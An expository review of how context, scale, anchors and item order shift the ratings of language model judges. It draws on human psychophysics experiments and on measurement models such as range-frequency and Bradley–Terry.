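# Context, range and anchoring effects in the ratings of language model judges

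## How language model judges give scores, and what psychophysics asks about ratings

A language model judge is a language model instructed to evaluate a text, usually one that another model wrote. Developers use judges for essays, advice, summaries and open-ended chat, where there is no answer key and human graders would take too long or cost too much. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

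Such verdicts are ratings, and psychologists have shown in experiments since the 1950s that the number a person gives an item depends partly on the other items, the person's previous response, numbers shown beforehand and the scale. A judge with the same tendencies would grade the same answer differently if the other answers changed. How this would appear in its scores depends on how the judge produces them.

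### One answer, two formats

An example from Zheng and colleagues' paper illustrates both of the usual formats. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One model, LLaMA-13B, replies with a list of nearly identical points about increasing the money supply. Another, Vicuna-13B, explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

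In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, labeled A and B, and picks the better one. Many prompts also allow a tie. In one comparison, GPT-4 judged answer A, from LLaMA, to be repetitive and lacking clear examples, and answer B to be relevant and accurate.

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single answer a number on a fixed scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical 1–5 prompt, which contains the user's instruction, the answer, a rubric that describes the standard for each score, and optionally a reference answer that would score 5. The judge writes feedback and then an integer. For the Vicuna answer, it might write two sentences about the answer's examples and then a 4.

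Prompts can be much shorter than this. The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists four criteria and calls for an integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The paper's pairwise prompt allows a verdict of A, B or a tie, but a tie only if the answers are "truly indistinguishable".

Zheng and colleagues noted a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers need ten scores but 45 comparisons. However, absolute scores may miss small differences between two particular answers, and they probably shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

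### From score tokens to a reported score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. When a judge using a 1–5 scale reaches the point where the score belongs, it computes a probability for each of the tokens "1" to "5". The final score can be the most probable of the five, a random draw according to their probabilities, or the mean, Σ s × p(s), which weights each score s by its probability p(s).

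The choice of rule matters more than it might seem. Here are two invented answers, X and Y:

| Answer | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

Answers X and Y tie when each gets its most probable score, but X leads by 0.7 when each gets its mean score. If one score is drawn at random for each answer, X wins 60% of the time, ties 34% and loses 6%. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most probable score as a main reason why a judge's scores and its comparisons contradict each other.

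Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the rules on answer pairs with a known human preference. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score at identifying the preferred answer in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, and accuracy was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the most probable score. Part of this gap comes from ties. Using the most probable score left 17% of the pairs tied for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that the mean did better in most of their runs, measured by correlation with human scores.

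Some providers don't expose token probabilities, but users can still estimate the mean score by sampling repeatedly. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes drawing eight scores per answer and averaging them, which leaves some noise in the estimate.

Writing an explanation before the score also changes the score distribution. In Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on RewardBench, the distribution's standard deviation averaged about 10% of the scale without an explanation and about 4% with one. They suggest that the explanation follows one line of reasoning, so the earlier uncertainty is lost. The most probable score is then close to the mean.

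All this affects how large a context effect looks. A context effect is a change in an item's rating that comes from something other than the item. Suppose a change in the prompt moves 0.08 of X's probability from "4" to "5". The mean rises only slightly, from 4.35 to 4.43, but the most probable score changes from 4 to 5. If the shift had been 0.07, the most probable score would have stayed at 4. So a count of changed scores and an average change in scores can lead to quite different conclusions about the same judge, and experiments that use different rules are not directly comparable.

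### Where the verdicts go

A benchmark combines a judge's verdicts over many prompts into one figure for each model tested, such as a mean score or a win rate against a baseline. A filter compares each score with a pass mark. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) concerns a judge that filters each step of another system in this way, and notes that an off-the-shelf model's decision boundary, learned in training, rarely matches the one the deployment needs. People who assemble training data also use judges as filters, though they often keep the top-scoring fraction instead of setting a pass mark.

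The verdict can also be a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 9 and used the mean score as the reward, because it separates answers more finely than a single integer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and absolute scoring with reward modeling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

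Different errors matter for these uses. If something in the prompt raises every score by 0.3, the ranking of models stays the same, but more items clear a fixed pass mark. If it raises some scores and lowers others, the ranking can change as well.

### What psychophysics asks

Psychophysics is the study of how the magnitudes people report relate to the stimuli. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size* (Fimbel, Michaud and Martin, 2009) describes a typical experiment. Twenty volunteers saw blue disks in 64 sizes, from 1.7 to 54 millimetres across, and clicked one of five letters to rate the size of each. For each person, every letter had a core of sizes that always got that letter, and wide margins in which the same disk got that letter on one trial and a neighbouring letter on another. Responses in the margins look much like those of a language model judge whose probability is split between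 "4" and "5". A small effect of context should be enough to change the response there.

Fimbel and colleagues describe the common view that a rating combines two steps. A person rating the size of a disk first forms an impression of how big it is, called a subjective magnitude, and then maps that impression to one of the available categories. The person may therefore call a disk "large" because it looked large, or because they had started to use the word more freely, even though the disk looked the same as ever.

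Context affects ratings in tasks like this. In the range-frequency model of the psychologist Allen Parducci, a rating is a compromise between an item's place in the range of items and its rank among them. People seem to need little context. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), 27 people sorted integers into five ordered bins while a screen displayed the running average of each bin. The averages after five integers generally resembled those after thirty.

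The two steps also apply to judges, but judges rate the quality of a text, which cannot be measured directly. Latent quality is the unobserved value on one dimension, such as helpfulness, that a score or choice is supposed to reflect. The impression is whatever internal estimate of that quality the model forms, and the mapping is whatever process turns that estimate into a score token.

While grading a financial advice assistant, Li and colleagues added one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt, and the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted. The shift could have come from either step, because the example may have changed the judge's impression of those answers or only what a 4 stands for. Rescaling can repair a change in the mapping if it keeps the order of the scores and creates no new ties, and a pairwise choice might avoid the change altogether. But rescaling cannot repair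 a changed impression, and a pairwise choice would probably inherit it.

Experiments on people show how hard it is to separate the steps. Researchers dispute which step produces anchoring, the pull of a numerical judgment towards an earlier number. According to one account, scale distortion, anchoring changes only the mapping from impression to number. After people think about a light animal, 1,000 pounds seems like more, so they use a smaller number to express the same impression of a giraffe. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, found some support for this. People who had first estimated an elephant's weight in pounds put a giraffe at 1,488 pounds on average, against 1,131 in a control group. Estimating the elephant's weight in tons, a different scale, had no such effect.

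But when they also asked whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant, the estimate in tons raised the giraffe's weight too, to 1,588 pounds. In a further experiment, people estimated a wolf's weight in pounds, compared the giraffe's weight with it, and then guessed the giraffe's height in feet. The average guess was 16.5 feet, against 19.8 without the wolf. Distortion of the pound scale would not obviously lower an estimate in feet. The typical estimate for the wolf, 100, is also larger than any sensible height for a giraffe, so the number alone should have raised the guesses. The result fits better with the idea that the comparison made people imagine a smaller giraffe. *Anchoring without scale distortion* also reports that anchors still worked when people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale between anchor and estimate, which scale distortion does not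 easily explain. Anchoring in people may well have several mechanisms.

### Similar behaviour and similar mechanism

Does a language model judge's rating of an item change when the item's wording stays the same but the items shown with it, its place in the order, a number visible in the prompt, or the scale changes? If so, does the rating move in the direction seen in people? The direction matters because a mediocre answer after a brilliant one could lose marks (contrast) or gain them (assimilation), and only one of these may match what people do in the same task.

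Finding the same effects in judges as in people would show similar behaviour, but not a similar mechanism. Zheng and colleagues noted that people also favour options in certain positions, but suspected that the judges' position bias came from their training data or their architecture, which processes text from left to right. A judge may also have learned a human pattern from human writing without sharing the process that produces it in people.

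Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that models' ratings of feelings partly resemble people's. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When each sum had its own prompt, the ratings flattened as the sums grew, as human ratings do, though far more sharply. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, the curve became almost straight, much as it does when people judge options side by side. But most of the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, while people in the same task rate the two about equally. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as a mapping from outcomes to the language of feeling, and explicitly not as evidence that models feel anything.

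A person who rates forty essays remembers some of them. Fimbel and colleagues flashed concentric circles between disks to wipe out visual memory, and still expected earlier judgments to influence later ones. A language model judge that grades each item in a fresh prompt, however, has no access to the previous item. Neighbouring items can affect a judge's scores only when several share a prompt, as in a batch, or when earlier verdicts stay in the conversation. In single-item grading, the context consists of the instructions, the scale, any examples or numbers in the prompt, and whatever the model learned in training about what a normal answer looks like.

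### What each kind of evidence can show

Human experiments indicate the direction and rough size of the effects to look for, because the experimenter knows the true value of what people are judging, such as the diameter of a disk or the value of an integer. Measurement theory can be used to infer latent quality from a set of verdicts under stated assumptions. For example, the Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise choices into one strength value per item. Only data can show whether a particular judge satisfies the assumptions.

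The best evidence for causal claims about judges comes from experiments that change one part of the prompt and hold the rest fixed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the numerical scale and converted all scores to a common 0–100 range. Compared with a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. Researchers can detect such a shift without a measure of true quality, because the judge scores the same answer in both conditions, but without that measure they can't tell which score was better. They also need a baseline, because if the judge samples its scores, some will change between two runs of an identical prompt.

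Comparisons with human raters can show whether a judge's scores track people's opinions and whether it uses the scale as they do. But context also affects people's ratings, so high agreement may mean that the judge and the raters both respond to quality, or that their scores are distorted in the same way.

Training runs are the most direct test of whether a distortion matters, but they are expensive and insensitive to small differences. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had a judge select training data under five formats, then trained 66 models on the selections and on baseline sets. The judge's selections beat random data, but no order among the formats emerged. With 300 test prompts and three training runs per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three to five percentage points in win rate, so Gondara and colleagues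 do not conclude that the formats are equivalent.

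## Experiments on human ratings: range, frequency, order and anchors

People rate a medium-sized square as larger when most of the other squares they see are small, and as smaller when most are large. Parducci's range-frequency model, from the 1960s, predicts how far the rating moves. According to the model, people try to make each category cover an equal part of the range of items and to use each category about equally often. Both aims lead to the same ratings when the items are spread evenly, but they conflict when the items bunch at one end, and people then compromise between them.

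Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write the model as three short equations. The range value R of an item with value S is its place between the lowest and highest items:

R = (S − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The frequency value F is the item's rank. For the i-th lowest of N items:

F = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

Both values run from 0 to 1, and the judgment J is a weighted average of the two:

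J = wR + (1 − w)F

If w is 1, an item's rating depends only on where it falls between the lowest and highest items in the set. If w is 0, the rating depends only on the item's rank in the set.

### The same square in two sets

Parducci and Douglas Wedell tested the model in 1986 with squares of different sizes and about 20 students per condition. Some students rated a positively skewed set, with many small squares and few large ones, and others rated a negatively skewed set, with the reverse.

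Their worked example has five sizes, five categories and 50 presentations. The smallest square appears 20 times, and the others appear 14, 8, 4 and 4 times. If only frequency counted, each category would receive ten presentations. The smallest squares would fill categories 1 and 2, and the next size would fill category 3 and take four places in category 4. The middle size would then take six places in category 4 and two in category 5, so its frequency value is (6 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 4.25. In the mirrored set, where the largest square appears 20 times, the same middle square takes two places in category 1 and six in category 2, so its frequency value is 1.75.

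The middle square's range value is 3 in both sets, assuming that the sizes are equally spaced. With w = 0.5, its rating is therefore 3.63 among mostly small squares and 2.38 among mostly large ones. The same calculation for all five sizes gives:

| Size | Range value | Frequency value, mostly small | Frequency value, mostly large | Rating, mostly small | Rating, mostly large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
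| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.00 | 2.71 | 4.50 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

Each square's rating moves away from the sizes that are common in the set, which is a contrast effect. The middle square's rating moves by 1.25 points, but the extreme squares' ratings move by only 0.25, because those squares are at the ends of the range whatever lies between them.

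The average rating is 2.58 for the mostly small set and 3.42 for the mostly large one. The mostly large set has the higher average because it contains more large squares, even though a square of any given size gets a lower rating there. If ratings depended on range values alone, the averages would be 2.16 and 3.84, so the compromise halves the difference between the sets. Someone who compared only the averages would see that one set has larger squares but would underestimate the difference in size.

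Tripp and Brown used payments to test the model's prediction about averages. Forty students each turned over 69 cards, one at a time, and rated their satisfaction with the credits on each card from 1 to 7. Every student received 966 credits in total, an average of 14 per card. Satisfaction averaged 4.49 in the group whose payments were mostly near the top of that group's range, and 3.77 in the group whose payments were mostly near the bottom of theirs.

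Two simpler theories fail to predict this. One is that people compare each payment with a single reference level, usually the average:

J = k × (S − average)

The average payment was 14 in both groups, so satisfaction should have been equal. The other theory, that people respond only to rank, also predicts equal satisfaction, because ranks from 1 to 69 have the same average however the payments are spaced.

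The range-frequency model also fitted each group's average ratings much better than range alone or rank alone. Among the 37 students whose data Tripp and Brown kept, it best described 21, while range alone best described eight and rank alone another eight. In a separate comparison with the single-reference-level model, the reference level fitted better for 16 of the 37. So a compromise between range and rank in averaged ratings doesn't prove that each person compromises. Part of it may come from averaging people who attend to range with people who attend to rank.

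### More categories, smaller shifts

The shift also depends on how many categories the scale has. In Parducci and Wedell's experiments, the weight on frequency, 1 − w, was .45 with three categories, .20 with nine, and smaller still on a 100-point scale. This decrease is called the category effect. If an item's frequency value differed between two sets by half the length of the scale, its rating would shift by more than a fifth of the scale with three categories, but only by a tenth with nine.

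One plausible reason is that a longer scale lets people give each size its own category and keep to it. With three categories and five sizes, some sizes must go in the same category, and people can decide which ones by how many squares they have already put in each category. Parducci and Wedell also found that the effect of skew fell by half when they asked students to identify each square by number, which fits this explanation.

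Context may change a rater's impression of an item, or only how the rater turns that impression into a response. Adding categories and numbering the squares both reduce the shift in ratings, which suggests that a good part of the shift arises when raters choose a response. If a square simply looked larger among small ones, neither change should matter much.

The shift also doesn't seem to require memory of earlier items. Students who saw the squares all at once and students who saw them one at a time showed similar shifts. Showing them all at once is more like giving a language model judge a batch to grade.

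### How soon the scale settles

Parducci and Wedell's students formed their scale within ten trials. Zhang and colleagues recently asked how much context is needed to form a usable scale, starting with a simulation. A program took the lowest and highest of the first ten values, spaced five categories evenly between them, and sorted 30 new values into those categories. The number of values in each category differed from the expected number by about 50% more than when the program was given the long-run end points. Using the first twenty values instead of ten hardly helped.

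They then tested people, who sorted integers into five bins, as described earlier, or sorted arcs of a circle by length. After five items, people already used the bins differently depending on the distribution. They put more items in the middle bin when the values followed a bell curve, and more in the lowest bin when small values were common.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the early pattern persisted. For each bin, the number of items after five trials correlated with the number after thirty at .38 to .62 for integers and .62 to .76 for arcs. However, the count after thirty includes the first five items. If people had put every item into its bin independently, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about .41, the square root of 5/30. The arc results are therefore better evidence of persistence than the integer results, which are weak. Ordinary raters also see no running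 averages and must remember their categories.

People didn't follow the simulated rule, which requires items in both end bins early on. After five trials they had left 47% of the end bins empty, compared with 30% of the other bins. They seem to have kept room for more extreme items. With arcs, where people know that a full circle is the maximum, 74 of 234 blocks still had at least one unused bin after thirty trials, compared with 19 of 243 with integers, which have no such limit. So the range that people use seems to include what they think could appear as well as what has appeared. Zhang and colleagues regard the results as consistent with Parducci's compromise but leave open how people arrive at it.

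### The previous item and the previous response

The order in which items are presented also affects ratings, but the range-frequency model ignores it. The clearest evidence comes from absolute identification, a task in which people hear or see one item from an ordered set and name its position. For example, someone might hear the seventh of ten tones ordered by loudness and have to say "7".

People can reliably identify only a few levels of a simple quality such as pitch. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), review experiments in which listeners could easily tell neighbouring tones apart, yet their answers carried only about 2.3 bits of information about a tone's pitch, equivalent to identifying about five tones perfectly. For most other simple qualities, such as saltiness, brightness and the length of a line, the limit is between roughly 1.5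 and 3.5 bits. Once people can distinguish the tones, spacing them more widely barely helps. A single rating of a simple quality on a hundred-point scale therefore probably distinguishes far fewer than a hundred levels.

People answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it is (assimilation) and further from the items before that (contrast). Contrast is the weaker effect and fades as more items intervene.

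Stewart and colleagues explain both with the relative judgment model. In this model people don't compare the current item with a stored scale. They judge how it differs from the previous item, and add that difference to the correct answer for the previous item, which the experimenter has just told them. If X(n) is the physical magnitude on trial n, the difference is

D(n) = A × ln(X(n) / X(n−1))

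where A is a constant that depends on the sense involved. The logarithm means that equal ratios of magnitude count as equal steps. Remnants of earlier differences then contaminate the current one:

contaminated D(n) = D(n) + a₁D(n−1) + a₂D(n−2) + …

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1 and shrink for older differences. Before noise, the answer is

answer(n) = correct answer(n−1) + contaminated D(n) / λ

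where λ is the difference that a person treats as one step on the response scale.

An invented example shows where the signs come from. The last three tones were numbers 3, 8 and 5, adjacent tones differ by one unit, and a₁ is 0.1. The true difference between the last two tones is −3. The earlier difference was +5, and a remnant of it, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, carries over. The listener therefore judges the current difference to be −2.5 and places the tone at 5.5 instead of 5, which is too close to the previous tone (8) and too far from the one before it (3). In general, the previous item has a weight of +a₁ and the one before it has a weight of −(a₁ − a₂), so the model produces assimilation to the first and weaker contrast with the second without separate mechanisms.

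Some of the best evidence for relative judgment comes from an experiment by Stewart and Chater. People identified the loudness of sounds that were randomly either pure tones or hisses. When the type of sound changed between trials, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy fell. Accuracy should have improved if that influence were merely a bias in an otherwise absolute judgment. A fall is expected if people rely on comparing each sound with the previous one and the change made that comparison harder.

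But people do seem to retain some absolute information. In other experiments, researchers changed the loudness of the whole set from one day to the next, and people's judgments leaned towards the previous day's mapping. Stewart and colleagues accept that people may have some long-term memory for magnitudes. They argue only that such memories are too poor for this task, or that people don't use them.

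It's harder to say what people assimilate to, because the previous item, the response to it and the feedback are usually similar. When researchers made lines dimmer and briefer, so that people often misjudged their length, responses shifted towards the previous line and not towards the previous response. In a guessing task with no items, guesses shifted towards the previous feedback, but again not towards the previous guess.

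People usually rate quality without feedback, and in that case the previous response does appear to affect the next one. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) analysed the ratings of 25 women who judged the attractiveness of 80 male faces, twice each, from 1 to 8. A separate group had already rated the same faces, which gave each face a baseline value. For each woman, Huang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the current rating from the current face's baseline value, the previous rating and the previous face's baseline value.

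Ratings moved towards the previous rating (average standardised coefficient +.21) and away from the value of the previous face (−.11). Of the 25 women, 24 showed the first effect, assimilation, and all 25 showed the second, contrast.

In points on the scale, the two effects almost cancel. The next rating was 0.21 points higher when the previous rating was one point higher, and 0.23 points lower when the previous face was one point more attractive. But a face one point more attractive also received a rating about 1.1 points higher, which adds back about 0.23 points. An experimenter who compared only the ratings given after attractive and unattractive faces might therefore find almost no difference, although both effects were present.

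Some of the apparent assimilation could be drift. If a rater temporarily becomes more generous, neighbouring ratings will all be high without one causing the next. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pegors and colleagues that rules out the simplest version of this, in which raters become more generous only about attractiveness. People alternated between rating the darkness of a person's hair and rating a person's attractiveness, and their attractiveness ratings still leaned towards the number they had just given for hair. A general drift towards higher numbers could still explain this result.

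Further experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the two effects have different causes. Showing people the true value of each item after they rated it eliminated the contrast but only weakened the assimilation. Speaking the rating aloud instead of pressing a key also weakened the assimilation. When faces alternated with ringtones, the contrast with the immediately preceding item disappeared, but ratings still leaned towards the previous rating. Huang and colleagues conclude that the contrast arises in perception, while the assimilation comes mainly from anchoring on the previous judgment, and partly from the habit of repeating a key press and from the number itself.

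### Successive yes/no decisions

Outside the laboratory, people's decisions are often biased away from their previous one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 US immigration judges. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in order of filing, so a strong case is no more likely to follow a weak one than another strong one. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant an application after granting the previous one than after denying it, and the average grant rate was 29%. The difference reached 3.3 points in the subsamples with the strongest effect, where they estimate that the order of cases alone reversed about 2% of decisions.

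In the other two settings, the researchers could also check whether decisions were right. In an experiment, loan officers in India reviewed old applications in random order. When their pay didn't depend on accuracy, they were eight percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved one, according to NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), a summary of the research. Stronger incentives for accuracy made the effect much smaller. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one, even when the pitch crossed in exactly the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is least obvious.

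Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after a good case they expect a worse one. Contrast would produce similar decisions, since an average case looks weak next to a strong one. The effect of contrast should grow with the quality of the previous case, but in the asylum and loan cases that quality had no further effect once Chen and colleagues accounted for the previous decision. But they measured quality imperfectly and don't rule out contrast.

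A yes/no format doesn't by itself produce this negative dependence. Huang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Taubert and colleagues in which people judged each face in a series as attractive or unattractive. Participants were more likely to say "attractive" after an attractive face, which is assimilation. The pace of the decisions doesn't seem to explain the difference, because umpires also decide within seconds of their last call. People's expectations about the sequence may matter more, though none of these experiments tests that directly. An official who grants about half of all applications may find three grants in a row suspicious, while a volunteer rating strangers' faces has little reason to expect any particular mixture.

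### Numbers shown beforehand

Anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand, can occur without a previous item. In the best-known demonstration, from the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. The gap between the medians was 36% of the gap between the two anchors.

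The people could see that the number came from a wheel. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect, although paying the loan officers for accuracy did reduce their bias.

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not far enough. Tversky and Kahneman also used insufficient adjustment to explain anchoring in general. This explanation competes with those discussed earlier, in which the anchor changes the scale or brings certain features of the item to mind.

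An anchor and an extreme item can push a rating in opposite directions. If a set of squares runs from 1 to 5 units, adding a 9-unit square lowers the range value of the 3-unit square from 0.5 to 0.25, so its rating should fall. A high number shown beforehand should raise the rating. An example item shown with its score combines the two, and the human results don't show which effect would be larger.

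### One at a time or side by side

The other items in these experiments shift a rating along a single dimension. When items differ in several ways, seeing them together can reverse which one people prefer. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

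People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average if it was intact and $20 if it was torn. People who saw both reversed this order, offering $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a flaw, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Seeing a second dictionary gives them a standard for comparison, so the number of entries affects their ratings more and the cover affects them less.

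The range-frequency model can't produce this reversal within one set, because an item with a higher value always has at least as high a range value and rank as an item with a lower one. The dictionaries' order reversed because people weighed the features differently, which changed their impression of overall quality. Rescaling the separate prices therefore wouldn't recover the order people chose when they saw both.

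Joint evaluation improves accuracy when the feature that becomes easier to compare is important, as the number of entries presumably is in a dictionary. But it also draws attention to differences that a user with only one of the items would never notice, and people who compare two items may favour one because of its position.

### The numbers printed on the scale

The numbers on a rating scale can change the answer even when the item, its neighbours and the question stay the same. In a survey published by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in 1991, German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". One version of the scale numbered the points from 0 to 10, and the other from −5 to 5.

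On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people chose a value from 0 to 5, but on the −5 to 5 scale, only 13% chose one of the equivalent values from −5 to 0. The negative numbers therefore moved answers towards the upper end.

Schwarz and colleagues attribute the shift to how respondents interpret the bottom label. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 but outright failure next to a −5, and fewer people want to place themselves near failure. The respondents presumably had the same view of their lives in both versions but understood the lower half of the scale differently. Adding five to every answer on the −5 to 5 scale would put both versions on the same 0 to 10 range, but the answers would still differ.

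## What scores and comparisons can recover in theory

Adding five to every answer didn't bring Schwarz's two scales into agreement. Some distortions are as easy to correct as that, though, and others do no harm in the first place. One way to sort them is to write a score as

score = f(q, c) + e

where q is the item's latent quality, c is the context in which the judge sees it, and e is random noise. The function f covers both steps of a rating, the impression and its mapping to a number. For an ideal judge, f(q, c) would equal q in every context. Averaging over many items or repeated runs shrinks the noise, but it doesn't correct an error in f.

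### Harmless and harmful distortions

Suppose that models P and Q each write two answers. The first column of numbers gives each answer's latent quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other columns give the scores of three flawed judges, without noise.

| | Quality | Judge adds 10 to everything | Judge reports 10 × √q | Judge adds 15 to Q2 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer P1 | 81 | 91 | 90 | 81 |
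| Answer P2 | 9 | 19 | 30 | 9 |
| Answer Q1 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 49 |
| Answer Q2 | 36 | 46 | 60 | 51 |
| Mean of P | 45 | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Mean of Q | 42.5 | 52.5 | 65 | 50 |
| Answers that reach 50 | P1 | P1, Q1 | P1, Q1, Q2 | P1, Q2 |

The judge that adds 10 to everything keeps the four answers in the same order, and P still leads by 2.5. The shift doesn't harm model rankings or training methods that subtract the average reward. But Q1 now reaches a pass mark of 50. Someone who knew about the shift could correct this by raising the pass mark to 60.

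The square root also keeps the answers in order, but it stretches differences at the bottom of the scale and squeezes them at the top. P's lead of 2.5 becomes a deficit of 5. This can happen because P wrote both the best and the worst answer, so the comparison depends on how much a bad answer lowers the average relative to how much a good one raises it. If P's share of answers above every possible mark were at least as large as Q's, no increasing mapping could put Q ahead.

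Economists have had this problem with surveys that ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that such answers reveal which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. Their tests rejected those conditions in all nine research areas they examined. A benchmark that averages 1–5 scores similarly assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is equal to the step from 4 to 5.

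In the last column, Q2 gained 15 points, perhaps because it shared a prompt with a very weak answer. Q2 now beats Q1, and Q beats P. No pass mark would admit Q1 and reject Q2, and rescaling the scores without changing their order wouldn't help. If an experimenter randomly chooses which answers share a prompt, such shifts behave like noise and should largely cancel when averaged over many answers, but they won't cancel if one model's answers always appear next to stronger ones.

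Real judges differ a lot in leniency, and correlation with human scores, a common basis for choosing a judge, doesn't reveal it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human raters on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more generous than the human raters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56, because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation.

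Subtracting one number per judge wouldn't fully correct for differences in severity, since severity also varied with essay quality. The paper treats its estimates of that variation as upper bounds, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human raters overrated, and any judge will look harsh on those.

### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

Choices carry no numbers, so recovering quality from them takes a model of how the judge chooses. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed one for items such as handwriting samples and children's drawings. Each time people look at a sample, they perceive a degree of excellence that fluctuates around the sample's typical value, S. The standard deviation of the fluctuations, σ, is larger for samples that are hard to judge. People pick whichever sample seems better at that moment, and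 the proportion of choices then gives the distance between the typical values:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the z-score for the proportion of choices for item 1. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. The correlation between the two fluctuations is r. A person in a generous mood overrates both samples, which makes r positive, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. Contrast makes r negative, because a sample that seems unusually good makes its neighbour seem worse.

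The simplest version, Case V, assumes that r is zero and that σ is the same for every item. With σ as the unit, the law becomes

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

so an item that wins 75% of its comparisons with another is 0.95 units better. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for items as complex as handwriting, but warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes the arithmetic easier. If A and B have strengths s(A) and s(B), then

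P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

and the difference in strength equals the log-odds that A wins. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each pair has odds of 3 to 1, which is a difference in strength of ln 3, or about 1.10. The differences add up, so A leads C by 2.20. This corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Case V predicts 91%, so it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

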